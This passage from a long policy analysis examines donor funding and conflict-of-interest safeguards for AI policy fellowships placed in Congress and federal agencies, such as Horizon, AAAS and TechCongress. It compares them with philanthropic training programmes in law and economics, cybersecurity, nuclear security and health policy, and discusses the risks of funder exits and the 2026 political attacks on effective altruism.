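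In the House, Daniel would not appear on any such form. The House Ethics Committee tells offices not to assign fellows duties that would directly or indirectly benefit their sponsor or anyone else they are affiliated with. In its example, a scientist paid by a drug company may advise the Science Committee if she avoids legislation that would directly benefit the company. But the Ethics Committee acknowledges that House rules technically cannot be enforced against people the House does not employ, and it advises offices to get fellows to agree to behave properly. Any penalty falls on the member, as when the committee found in the 1990s that Newt Gingrich had made improper use of volunteers.

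### Missing forms

Senate offices have often ignored their own reporting rule. POGO examined 442 reports the Senate received between April 2016 and July 2018 and found that about 14% did not identify who paid the fellow. Many fellows had no paperwork at all. AAAS's alumni directory listed 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018, but only 30% of those fellows had filed both of the forms the Senate requires. The rate was 50% in 2018. Some fellows named AAAS as their sponsor when one of its partner organisations had paid them.

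POGO's figures are eight years old, so compliance may have improved since, and they do not cover AI fellows separately. At the time, anyone who wanted to read the forms had to visit the Senate's records office in person.

Some of the closest links POGO found between a fellow's host and a sponsor's finances were outside AI. UT-Battelle, the contractor that manages Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had kept at least one fellow in Senator Lamar Alexander's office every year since 2006. In 2015, while UT-Battelle was paying a fellow in his office $168,000 a year, Alexander chaired the subcommittee that sets the laboratory's budget and led an effort to exempt the national laboratories from a law on information technology spending. POGO did not show that the fellow had worked on the exemption, but UT-Battelle stood to gain from the office's work.

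### The charge against Horizon

Stretton made his charge against Horizon to Politico in October 2023. He said fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have specific policy interests, or draft legislation from which their backers might gain. He also said Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic meant the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask where the money came from.

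Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, answered that the fellowship does not pursue policy goals, and Horizon has a policy of independence from its donors. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows who had worked at large AI companies were not necessarily on the companies' side, and some were quite critical of them. Zwetsloot had himself been an OpenAI contractor for a few months.

Stretton's phrase about the AI industry fits the AAAS cohort better than it fits Horizon, which takes no corporate money. Horizon's link to the industry is one donor's investment, and he has promised to give away the profits. Stretton's objection to policy interests is also very broad, since almost anyone who pays for AI fellows cares about AI policy. A strict ban would end most private AI fellowships, including those that Horizon's critics might prefer. His financial objection is narrower and stronger.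 In 2022 the donor's foundation supplied almost all of Horizon's income while he held shares in Anthropic, and a senator's constituents had no easy way to learn this from the Senate's records.

Horizon's reply addresses donors who give instructions, but not the possibility that its own staff might go easy on a donor's company because they need the next grant. No ethics rule for Congress or the agencies covers that problem. Horizon's reserves are a better protection than its independence policy, which depends on staff to enforce it against the people who pay them.

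### Safeguards

Publishing the names of donors is the simplest safeguard. Brookings, a large Washington think tank, has published a list of its donors since 1983 and names the funder of a particular report or event. Companies, corporate foundations and governments cannot give anonymously. Individuals and private foundations can ask to, though Brookings discourages it. Moskovitz could have asked to remain unnamed there, but Anthropic could not, so the policy is much better at disclosing money from companies than money from the people who own them.

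POGO also places fellows in Congress, and its rules for them are stricter than those of either chamber. It posts each fellow's pay and supervising office online, and the fellow agrees not to work on anything that would benefit POGO. Its staff may talk to fellows only about employment matters, such as pay. Finalists must disclose their organisational affiliations, and some have had to sell assets or stay out of certain work. These rules would be harder to apply to AI specialists, who would have little left to do if they had to avoid every bill that might affect an AI company. A programme like Horizon's would need to limit recusal to bills that affect the donor's or the fellow's own companies.

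TechCongress tries to prevent conflicts of interest. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, provided its first money, but its founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon that it had since given up corporate funding and relied on foundations such as Knight and Ford. It also avoids applicants who want to work only on AI or only on cryptocurrency. A generalist's work is less likely to overlap with any one donor's investments. The drawback is that an office drafting a bill on advanced chips may get someone who knows more about broadband. Refusing corporate money also doesn't rule out gifts from companies' shareholders, and TechCongress has received a grant from Horizon.

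Barring donors from selection, as AAAS and Horizon do, prevents the most blatant abuse and is easy for a programme to adopt. Donors can still decide which subjects get fellows, so the rule works best alongside disclosure. POGO has urged the House to adopt the Senate's reporting rule and both chambers to put the forms online. The forms would reveal more if sponsors also had to name their largest donors. AAAS would then have had to list five AI companies in 2023, and Horizon would have had to list Good Ventures.

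## What happened when philanthropy trained people for other policy fields?

The main AI policy fellowships are about ten years old at most, so it is too early to know how their funding affects officials, or a field, over several decades. In other fields, American donors have paid since the 1970s to teach economics to judges, place doctors and nurses in Congress, and train specialists in nuclear weapons and cybersecurity. Two of the largest funders have since withdrawn, so there is some evidence of what happens to trainees after their donor stops paying.

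### Economics lessons for judges

Henry Manne was an early leader of law and economics, a movement that applies economics to law and assesses legal rules largely by their costs and benefits. In 1976 his Law and Economics Center, then at the University of Miami and now at George Mason University, began a two-week economics course for federal judges, which ran once or twice a year until 1998. The centre paid for a beachside hotel and invited the judges' families. Much of the money came from corporations and pro-business foundations. Manne recalled that he asked eleven large companies for $10,000 each, with a pitch he "related … heavily to antitrust", and that all eleven paid.

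By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended the course. Judges appointed by presidents of both parties praised it, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who found the teaching "far more intense than the Florida sun".

*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) tested whether the course changed judges' decisions, using about 200,000 appeals court cases from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences from the lower federal courts. The Quarterly Journal of Economics published the study in February 2026. It is the best test so far of whether privately funded training changes what officials do.

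Judges who signed up for an economics course may already have thought differently from judges who did not, so comparing the two groups would have been misleading. Ash and colleagues therefore compared attenders with one another. The organisers admitted judges in order of application and often had too many applicants, so the year in which a judge attended depended partly on the queue. The model was:

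Y = α(judge) + α(court, year) + γ × After + controls + ε

Y is a decision, such as a vote against a government agency. The first α controls for each judge's permanent leanings, and the second controls for whatever was happening in that court in that year. Because courts assign cases more or less at random, the second α also makes the judges' caseloads comparable. After equals 1 once the judge has taken the course, and γ is the course's estimated effect.

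Suppose one judge took the course in 1980 and a colleague on the same court took it in 1984. If the first judge's votes shifted between 1981 and 1983 and the colleague's did not, the shift would count as an effect of the course in the model. From 1984 both had taken it, so the comparison can measure only short-run effects.

| Outcome | Estimated change after the course | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
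| Economic language in appeals court opinions | Up 0.3 standard deviations | Fades in the long run |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16 to 17 percentage points | Votes may have been shifting before the course |
| Prison sentence after a conviction | Up 6 points | Earlier trends may explain part of it |
| Prison sentence for a drug crime | Up 4 points | Could be chance |
| Votes in antitrust cases | Unclear | Only about 100 cases |

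Some details suggest that the teaching itself had an effect. After the course, judges used more economic concepts but didn't use more of the language of law journals or statistics, so they had not simply become more academic. The smaller effect on drug sentences also fits the teaching, since one lecturer was Milton Friedman, who favoured legalising recreational drugs.

The estimated increase in votes against agencies is large but less secure than it looks. An earlier draft quoted by The Intercept (2018) called the increase "sharp and sudden", but in the 2024 version, three of the four main specifications show judges already moving that way in the three years before they attended the course. That earlier movement disappears when the model accounts for how many of a judge's colleagues had attended, or for each judge's own trend. The estimated increase itself disappears when Ash and colleagues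 give more weight to the busiest courts and periods instead of weighting each judge's year equally. They concede that some judges may have enrolled because their views were already changing.

They also estimated how much the course contributed to the courts' move to the right, using a smaller set of cases that researchers had labelled by hand as liberal or conservative. Their most cautious estimate is that attending made a judge 5 percentage points more likely to vote conservatively in an economic case. Since 40% of appeals court judges attended, this would raise the average conservative voting rate by 2 points. That rate rose by about 20 points between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s, so the course could account for a tenth of the rise. This is a rough calculation, and the hand-labelled set covers only 5% of cases.

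The training's effects did not clearly match the donors' interests. Manne had raised the money by talking about antitrust, where the effect is unclear. Companies would probably have welcomed the votes against regulators, but it is hard to see what they gained from longer prison terms, and the course did not emphasise criminal law. Training in a general way of thinking can affect decisions that neither the donor nor the teacher had in mind.

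A course can favour one side without instructions or a hand-picked audience. The organisers of an economics course for judges did not choose which judges came, and they invited liberal economists such as Paul Samuelson as well as conservatives. But George Priest, who taught on the course, said that liberals got topics far from their usual work and that a liberal teaching supply and demand was "hardly dangerous". Anyone checking an AI policy course for balance would therefore need to know what each speaker taught, as well as how many came from each side.

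The closest parallel in AI is a course for people already in office, such as the Foundation for American Innovation's fellowship for conservative staff. Even there, the effect would not be the same size as it was for judges. A federal judge has a job for life and issues binding rulings, while a congressional aide has to persuade a member who answers to voters, so the same change in an aide's views would probably change policy less. The effect would also be much harder to detect, because judges decide thousands of similar cases and Congress passes few laws on AI.

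### Hewlett and cybersecurity

In 2014 the Hewlett Foundation set out to create a profession of people who understood both the technology and the policy of cybersecurity. The field had plenty of engineers and many security officials, but few people who knew both. Hewlett's ten-year Cyber Initiative aimed to train such people and give them places to work. According to Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023), the foundation spent $163.6 million, including $157 million on 344 grants.

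The Hewlett Foundation started with universities, giving $15 million each to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford and Berkeley. These three grants made up about 70% of the money approved by early 2018 (Hewlett Foundation, 2018), but only 29% of the final total. Later money went to think tanks, training for journalists and, in 2022 and 2023, four institutions that mainly serve minority students. Interviewees wished Hewlett had funded these four institutions sooner, because they missed years of advice and contacts that earlier grantees had received.

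Enrolment in cyber programmes at the funded universities rose, and other universities started their own. But demand for graduates with cyber policy expertise was still low in 2023, after nearly ten years of grants. Hewlett had found it easier to produce specialists than to get employers to create posts for them. Placement fellowships avoid part of this problem by starting with a host office, though the host does not have to create a permanent job.

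An evaluation that the Hewlett Foundation commissioned in 2020 found that tenure committees gave academics little reason to work across disciplines, and that programmes struggled to win over university leaders. An AI governance centre that needs computer scientists and lawyers to work together would face the same difficulty.

Hewlett paid for Informing Change's evaluation, which relied heavily on interviews with grantees, Hewlett's staff and other funders. Grantees' praise is therefore weak evidence, but their complaints are more persuasive. Some thought Hewlett's large early grants had put off other funders, who might have concluded that the field did not need their money. They also thought Hewlett should have brought those funders in as partners from the start. The evaluators still thought it made sense for Hewlett to go first, because few foundations will take a risk on results that are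 so hard to measure.

It is also hard to say how much of the growth Hewlett caused. Cyberattacks were in the news throughout the decade, and in 2017 they led the foundation's board to renew the initiative a year early. In *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative*, the foundation asked whether its grants had created the growing interest or benefited from it, and answered that they had done both. Funders of AI governance will have the same problem, since their largest increases in spending came around the time ChatGPT made AI a subject for legislatures.

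Hewlett's 2017 renewal budgeted for grants only until 2023, and the foundation paid for fundraising advice to prepare grantees for its exit. Informing Change expected the university programmes to continue but was unsure whether the think tanks had enough money to last. At least one university centre has since become useful to AI governance. *An Eye on the Future* (2023), from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, lists fellows of an AI Policy Hub among the people the centre trains.

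### MacArthur and nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation had funded work on nuclear weapons since the 1980s. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) reports that the foundation gave about $15 million of the roughly $47 million that private philanthropy gave the field each year between 2014 and 2020. Much of the foundation's money was flexible, and it supported several organisations that had few other major donors.

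In February 2021, the MacArthur Foundation told its nuclear grantees that it was leaving the field. Since the mid-2010s it had run "Big Bets", large programmes meant to produce major change within a limited time. According to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*, an assessment had found no "clear line of sight" from the nuclear grants to the results the foundation wanted in that period. Grantees objected that five to ten years was an unrealistic deadline. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association pointed out that governments and experts had been working to limit nuclear material since the 1960s.

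MacArthur gave three years' notice and about $30 million in final grants. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) reports on 62 interviews about what those grants achieved. Of ten established organisations that received a combined $12.8 million, nearly half had found some replacement funding, and most were worried about sustaining their work. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation was less worried, because MacArthur had supplied too little of its budget for the loss to endanger it.

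The people with the least secure jobs seem to have suffered most. MacArthur gave $5.5 million of its final funding to 13 organisations to bring new people into the field, especially women, people of colour and the young. At the same time, it was withdrawing money that might have paid their salaries. A few grantees told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of a lack of money and poor working conditions. This evidence comes from only a few grantees, but it is plausible, since organisations that cut staff often start with short contracts and recent recruits.

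Alexandra Toma, who had spent more than 15 years in philanthropy, predicted in a 2022 report with "very high confidence" that the exit would cause a massive and perhaps irreversible brain drain. A fund run by Founders Pledge, which was urging donors to support the field, helped pay for the report. Toma's funding forecast was milder. She expected a gap of about $5 million a year, because Longview Philanthropy planned to give around $10 million. Four years later, Gross wrote in *The Quiet Erosion of Nuclear Expertise in an Age of Competing Crises* that openings for young specialists had narrowed. Gross, who belongs to a young leaders' programme, gives no figures for posts and blames both the fall in funding and a wider loss of public interest since the Cold War.

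The decline had begun before MacArthur left. Five large funders, including MacArthur, set up N Square about eight years before its *After Eight* came out. They wanted to encourage new approaches in the nuclear field, which they already thought was "small, siloed, and shrinking". So MacArthur's departure probably sped up a decline that would have continued anyway.

Other donors have replaced some of the money. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reported the $10.2 million joint commitment, led by the Carnegie Corporation of New York. That is about two-thirds of what MacArthur used to give in a year. The consortium received more than 500 applications in its first call and funded 12, according to the Global Challenges Foundation. In January 2026 the Carnegie Corporation of New York (2026) announced $8.2 million in grants to 20 organisations, including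 one for a programme to train new nuclear security professionals.

Two of the consortium's founding members, Longview and Founders Pledge, also advise donors on catastrophic risk from AI. Part of the money that one foundation gave to nuclear security has therefore been replaced by money from advisers who could decide that AI needs it more.

### Fifty years of health fellows

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's Health Policy Fellows programme, the model for TechCongress, began in 1973. The foundation funds it, and the National Academy of Medicine runs it. More than 300 people have taken part, about six a year, compared with 35 in Horizon's 2026 cohort. Fellows are usually well into careers in medicine, nursing, social work or a related profession. They spend three and a half months meeting officials, legislators, lobbyists and think tanks before they join a congressional office or federal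 agency.

Coulton's *Bridging Practice and Policy* collects alumni's memories for the programme's fiftieth anniversary. David Keahey, a fellow in 2015–16, attended a meeting where congressional staff from both parties were leaning towards limiting who could prescribe buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction. Keahey, the only clinician in the room, pointed out that physicians are scarce in rural areas and that many patients see nurse practitioners or physician assistants. The eventual law let both groups prescribe the drug.

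Supporters of technology fellowships hope for this kind of help, in which a fellow supplies one fact about how the world works while staff are drafting a rule. Keahey remembers it as decisive, and it may have been, but the professions concerned could have made the same point to Congress themselves. Another alumnus, Jay Noren, said his career might have followed the same course without the fellowship, only more slowly. The academy published these recollections to celebrate its programme, and they include no comparison with unsuccessful applicants.

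Many fellows return to their home institutions afterwards. Noren went back to the University of Wisconsin, where leaders began to involve him in their dealings with Congress and the state legislature. RWJF Health Policy Fellows' *Bringing Knowledge Home* treats this as a success, although it also describes fellows who caught "Potomac fever" and stayed in Washington. Horizon wants to move people into policy for good, so it would be less pleased if most of its alumni went back to their old employers. Doctors return to hospitals or medical schools, but many AI fellows would be returning to companies that Congress may want to regulate.

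The programme shows that a fellowship can last half a century with one main funder. It has survived partly because it is a small part of a large field. If the foundation stopped funding it, Congress would lose a few useful advisers each year, and nearly all the alumni would still have jobs.

### How mature is each field?

Field maturity is how far a field can get by without any particular donor. Four measures help to judge it:

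- career paths, meaning enough permanent jobs for people to move up without leaving
- academic homes, meaning university departments or centres that teach the subject and can employ its researchers
- shared standards, meaning some agreement on what counts as good work
- variety of funders, meaning several independent sources of money for the same kind of work

MacArthur's evaluators used a similar list, the Strong Field Framework, which also covers a field's sense of identity and its public support. They found that nuclear security had a vast body of knowledge but no shared identity. They also found that the same people had led the field for decades, which made it hard for newcomers to establish themselves.

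The placings in this table are judgements, and those for health policy and for law and economics are based partly on how long each field's profession has existed.

| Field | Career paths | Academic homes | Shared standards | Variety of funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health policy | Strong, with clinical work to return to | Strong | Strong on medical evidence, weaker on policy | Wide |
| Law and economics | Strong, through law schools and courts | Strong | Fairly strong, taken from economics | Narrow for the early judges' course, wider now |
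| Cybersecurity policy | Growing, but few posts for policy graduates in 2023 | Fairly strong | Weak, with technical and policy experts still divided | Narrow until 2023, uncertain since |
| Nuclear security | Weak for newcomers | Moderate | Strong on published research, divided over deterrence | Narrow |
| AI governance | Growing, but many posts are temporary | Moderate, though much training takes place elsewhere | Weak | Wide for research, narrow for placements |

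AI governance most resembles cybersecurity policy around the middle of Hewlett's initiative. It has university centres, including CSET at Georgetown, but many newcomers learn the subject through fellowships outside universities. Researchers who worry about catastrophe and those who study present harms often disagree about which problems matter and which methods to trust. Many foundations fund AI research and advocacy, but a few donors supply most of the money for the best-known placements.

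Policy fields do not necessarily mature with age. Nuclear security is several decades older than cybersecurity policy, yet it has too few funders and little room for young people. Donors have supported it for decades, but it still depends on them. The field of law and economics became secure much faster because its graduates could work in law schools and courts, which already existed and had their own funding.

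### The same grant in a young field

If a donor pays for 25 new posts for five years, the people in them make up 0.5% of a field with 5,000 other posts and a third of a field with 50. If a tenth of the other posts fall vacant each year, the large field has 500 openings a year, enough for all 25 people when the grant ends. The small field has five a year, so hiring all 25 would take five years, even if nobody else were hired.

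The donor's influence in the small field would also continue after the salaries ended. Ruth, the hypothetical student, might be one of the 25. A few years later she could be choosing the next fellows, writing the reading list and reviewing papers. In health policy, her preferences would compete with those of thousands of older colleagues, but AI governance may have only a few people in each of those roles, and the same donor may have trained several of them.

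MacArthur's final grants show how a large funder's priorities can spread through a small field. The foundation wanted nuclear organisations to become more diverse. The 13 recipients of its grants for new voices had adopted 63 policies or practices on diversity and inclusion, 33 of them during the final grant period. The protests of 2020 were pushing employers in the same direction, so MacArthur was not the only influence.

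Changing what a field believes was harder. MacArthur gave $4.3 million to five organisations to challenge deterrence theory, the idea that the threat of retaliation prevents nuclear attack. The grants started projects and drew in new people, but grantees and other experts told the evaluators that the theory had not fundamentally changed. Two years is a short time for scholarship to change, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's growing arsenal affected the debate far more than any foundation could. Donors to AI governance may likewise find it easier to influence who works in the field and what they study than what they conclude.

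The risk of a sudden exit is also greater in a small field. MacArthur gave three years' notice, but that could not create jobs that other donors were unwilling to fund. Hewlett chose its end date about six years ahead, which at least let universities plan. But a donor that stays permanently can make a field dependent on it, as MacArthur's long support for nuclear organisations did. Donors are probably safest if they start alongside other funders and help employers create permanent posts, which Hewlett's critics wished it had done.

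### Rich companies

The comparison with older fields is weakest on company money. Nuclear policy nonprofits never had a large commercial employer competing to hire their young analysts. Cybersecurity had a wealthy industry, but its companies mainly wanted people to protect networks and build products, and Hewlett found that there were still few jobs for policy graduates.

AI companies are richer and more interested in policy. Anthropic's $150 million fellowship for nonprofits costs almost as much as Hewlett's entire ten-year initiative. Meta's $26 million of lobbying in 2025 was more than Hewlett spent on cyber policy in an average year. If a large foundation left AI governance, companies could hire many of the people it had trained. The number of specialists seems to have fallen in nuclear security. It might not fall in AI governance, but more of the specialists would work for the firms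 that governments are trying to regulate.

Company money could also make AI governance look more mature than it is. If AI companies endowed professorships and hired former fellows for their policy teams, the field would gain a place in universities, career paths and funders. But it could still have very few specialists free to criticise those companies, in which case legislators would find it no easier to get independent advice.

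## Can the pipelines survive without their present funders?

Training programmes with links to AI safety have twice lost a source of funding. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund collapsed in November 2022, and Good Ventures withdrew from several small areas in 2024. Both events hurt small programmes for newcomers, but no public account shows that either forced a placement fellowship in Congress or a federal agency to close.

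### The FTX collapse

The FTX Future Fund made about $130 million of grants and investments in its first months. When FTX went bankrupt, some grantees had not yet received the money the fund had promised them. Others had received it but hesitated to spend it, because the people winding up a bankrupt company can sometimes demand recent payments back (a clawback) to repay its creditors.

AI Safety Camp is a part-time online programme that puts newcomers into research teams. It mainly covers technical research, but also takes projects that aim to restrict AI development. *Funding case AI Safety Camp* reports that the organisers had frozen $255,000, about a year's pay for three staff, in case of a clawback. Their operations coordinator left, and the other two organisers ran the next camp, for about 150 people, without pay. They still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but only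 for participants' stipends.

AI Safety Camp had 251 participants over its first eight rounds. Six alumni worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, including both of its co-founders. Even so, the camp did not regain its old budget. The organisers estimated that a normal camp would cost $313,000, and a minimal one, with two people on salaries for four months, $58,000. They raised enough for a minimal tenth camp. In their next appeal, *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11*, they wrote that they could not continue without private donors, and that $15,000 would let them help ten projects but not run a full programme.

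The camp had asked Open Philanthropy in early 2023 to cover the frozen money, and Open Philanthropy declined. One organiser suggested that the camp did not fit the funder's grant programmes because it had no university affiliation and did not select heavily for "highly promising" young people. The organiser also suggested that their own harsh online criticism of Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies may have played a part. The organiser had also heard that another training organisation, in order to get funding, chose research subjects that Open Philanthropy's staff liked. That would be a clear case of funder influence, but the story is second-hand and comes from a disappointed applicant.

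Funders may have thought the camp was not good enough. A commenter on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* estimated a more than 30% chance that they had a good reason to decline. An evaluator for two other funds had told the organisers that most of the camp's projects did not interest him much. Outsiders can't tell whether the rejection was fair. With more large funders, though, the camp would have had more chances to find one that disagreed with Open Philanthropy.

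Open Philanthropy did help many others. Its *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* invited requests from people FTX's fund had not paid and from people who wanted to set their grants aside for FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 to help individual grantees change career plans, and made separate grants to organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* lists this emergency programme alongside support for BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses. The rescue kept people in the field but left more of them reliant on the largest remaining donor.

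Small training organisations can be short of money even without a crisis. The Legal Priorities Project, which introduced law students to catastrophic risks, raised about $1.3 million in 2022 and spent about $1.1 million. It needed at least $1.1 million more to maintain its work through 2023. Its one-week summer institute drew 473 applicants for 35 places, yet the project planned only "at least one, but ideally two" training programmes for the following year. Open Philanthropy was among its supporters. Longterm Wiki's *Legal Priorities Project — Law & AI Summer Research Fellowship* records a $75,000 grant for its fellowship on law and AI.

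### Good Ventures changes its mind

The second loss occurred because a donor that still had plenty of money chose to withdraw. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a few areas worth less than 5% of its annual giving, and that by default it would not enter new ones. It said its leaders had too little time to engage with so many subjects. Good Ventures made the decision itself, without Open Philanthropy's staff, so a programme could lose its funding even if the people who assessed its grant were satisfied with it.

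Neither organisation published a list of the areas, so grantees had to learn them from one another. In the forum discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, the head of Leaf, which works with high-school students, wrote that Open Philanthropy had stopped making community-building grants aimed at minors. Leaf was short of money partly as a result, and its head knew of no replacement funder. Leaf works with people at the start of the pipeline, years before they could apply to Horizon.

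Some animal welfare groups did better. The Shrimp Welfare Project had received 80% to 90% of its funding from Open Philanthropy, and another foundation, the Navigation Fund, agreed to fill the gap until the end of 2026, roughly one extra year. The episode suggests that replacement donors may appear quickly for some causes but not others. It is weak evidence of how a placement fellowship would cope, because none of the groups that described their losses in the discussion places fellows in government.

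One contributor to the discussion, who had talked to several people at or close to Open Philanthropy, believed that it was very hesitant to fund anything associated with the American right. Another called a similar claim false without giving evidence. Others pointed to past grants to the Niskanen Center for work on immigration and to the American Conservative Union for a criminal justice programme, so Open Philanthropy had funded groups outside the left, though not on AI. In October 2025 Good Ventures became willing to consider a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy, case by case, so it had probably been more restrictive until then.

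Moskovitz and Tuna, who fund Good Ventures, also intend to give away their whole fortune and leave no permanent endowment. Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Good Ventures was approaching the rate of spending this required. At the couple's 2025 rate of about $800 million a year, the roughly $10 billion in their foundation would last about 12 years if its investments earned nothing. Investment gains, including any from Anthropic, could extend this by years. Either way, AI governance has longer to prepare than nuclear security had when MacArthur left.

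Horizon spent about $5 million in total in 2024. Pay and benefits for 35 regular fellows at the 2026 rates would cost about $4.6 million a year before Horizon paid its own staff, so its reserves would no longer cover nearly four years of spending.

Some European training has depended on the same donor. Open Philanthropy's *Training for Good operating costs and EU Tech Policy Fellowship* describes two grants totalling $461,069 for a seven-month programme that helps people start careers in technology policy. The money paid for two cohorts and some of the organisation's general costs. Without such grants, the programme would need to raise perhaps $200,000 for each cohort, a large sum for a small charity, though not for a government.

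### The campaign against the donors

In 2023 a Politico investigation questioned Open Philanthropy's influence on Congress, but the Trump administration's attacks went much further. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traced his argument to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture. She had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict AI rules or a halt to development. By her count, a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, had spent more than $1 billion on work related to AI's risks to human survival.

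Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The comparison can't show that donors caused the gap, because the two countries differ in media, politics and much else. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers these donors emphasise. His point is weaker now. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But by then the heads of the largest AI companies had given similar warnings, so the poll does not show what the donors' money achieved.

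The campaign resumed in September 2026, after those company heads called for slower development. Trump called the fear of AI a hoax. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that Under Secretary Emil Michael called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian". According to Forlini, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to "strong arm" the military. Yáñez-Richards reported for the Spanish news agency EFE that Shyam Sankar of the defence software company Palantir had compared the movement's concern with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism.

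Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, reported that a memo was also circulating in the White House, written by a Trump political adviser who did not work there. It described effective altruism as a fringe movement that "built the AI-doom pipeline". Its main targets were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, and it drew attention to her marriage to Holden Karnofsky, who once ran Open Philanthropy. The memo also attacked veganism, abortion and concern for "possible machine minds", which have little to do with who funds Senate fellows.

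### Effects on fellows and grants

There is no public evidence that any fellow has lost a placement, or any programme a grant, because of the campaign. Reports of the campaign do not identify an office that turned a fellow away or a donor who withdrew. The passages of the memo that Curi and Caputo quote do not name any fellowship.

At least one programme has carried on as before. GovAI ran its Washington fellowship from June to August 2026, before the Pentagon's post, and was still inviting applications for future rounds in its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), published on 19 October. Horizon closed applications for its 2027 cohort about two weeks before the post, so the number of applicants will not show whether the campaign put people off.

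A better test will come in April and May 2027, when Horizon matches that cohort with host offices. If far fewer agencies interview its fellows than in 2026, while congressional offices interview as many as before, the administration's hostility would be a likely cause. Outsiders would see this only if Horizon published the numbers, because agencies would not announce that they had ignored applications, and fellows hoping for government careers would have good reason not to complain.

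The risk depends heavily on where a fellow works. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can end an assignment at any time, so a hostile administration could remove fellows quickly. It could not dismiss a fellow from a senator's office, since the senator decides whom to host. Horizon's Rapid Response Fellowship, which works only with the executive branch, is therefore more exposed than TechCongress.

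Public money does not remove the political risk. The Truman Scholarship, which supports students who plan careers in public service, is federally funded. *Truman Scholarship, a Democrat 'Talent Pipeline,' on Path to Reform* (Rodriguez, 2026), published in the conservative Daily Signal, reported that a House committee was moving to change the scholarship after complaints that it favoured Democrats. A government programme can end when power changes hands, as the Presidential Management Fellows Program did, just as a private one can when a donor loses interest.

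### More donors and more parties

Leaders of the effective altruism movement have mostly responded by explaining their ideas better. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP, in the Khaleej Times report, that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them, and that the attention was a chance to open up. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired the movement, answered the Pentagon in a newspaper column, *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*. He pointed to GiveWell, which estimates that the more than $2.6 billion given to its recommended charities will save more than 340,000 lives. This defends the movement's record on poverty well, but it does not settle whether a few donors should pay for so many AI policy fellowships.

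The programmes can reduce the risk by finding donors outside Moskovitz and Tuna's circle and partners in both parties. Horizon's joint workshop with the Foundation for American Innovation is one such partnership. According to Transformer, the foundation also co-sponsors the AI Policy Leadership Network, which offers senior policymakers dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. A conservative partner may protect Horizon from the charge that it serves one side, but the trips create a different problem because they give the companies time with senior officials.

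Former Obama and Biden officials are building a programme for Democrats. Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* describes the American Innovation Policy Forum, which aims to define a centre-left position on AI before the 2028 election. Its founder, Alex Roark, worked at the Federal Communications Commission under Biden. The forum planned to hold public meetings around the country and then have its fellows brief lawmakers from autumn 2026. The announcement does not name a funder, so the forum should face the same questions about donors as Horizon and the conservative fellowship.

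Partisan programmes reduce the field's political risk, because whichever party wins will probably want alumni from its own side. But one side's programmes may be a poor substitute for the other's. A Democratic committee chair who loses a Horizon fellow will probably not want a graduate of the conservative fellowship. And if the same few donors paid for programmes on both sides, the field would still depend on those donors.

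### Congress could hire its own experts

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 as its own source of technical advice. Over 23 years, the office produced about 750 reports, or more than 30 a year. Committee heads requested them, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. Republicans abolished the office in the 1990s as part of Newt Gingrich's drive for smaller government.

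The office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or $45 million in today's money, according to Transformer. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, who has argued for bringing it back, estimates that a successor would need closer to $100 million. That is about 20 times what Horizon spent in 2024. Congress would get a permanent institution that answers to both parties and has no donors. Its staff would still have to avoid conflicts of interest over their own shares and future jobs, and a hostile majority could abolish it again.

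Congress has rebuilt part of this capacity inside the Government Accountability Office, its audit agency, which set up a science and technology assessment team in 2019. The team has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for the old office. Adding staff to an existing agency attracts less attention than founding a new one, so this may be the easiest public option to expand. But the team writes for Congress as a whole and cannot work alongside a legislative aide who has an hour to check an amendment.

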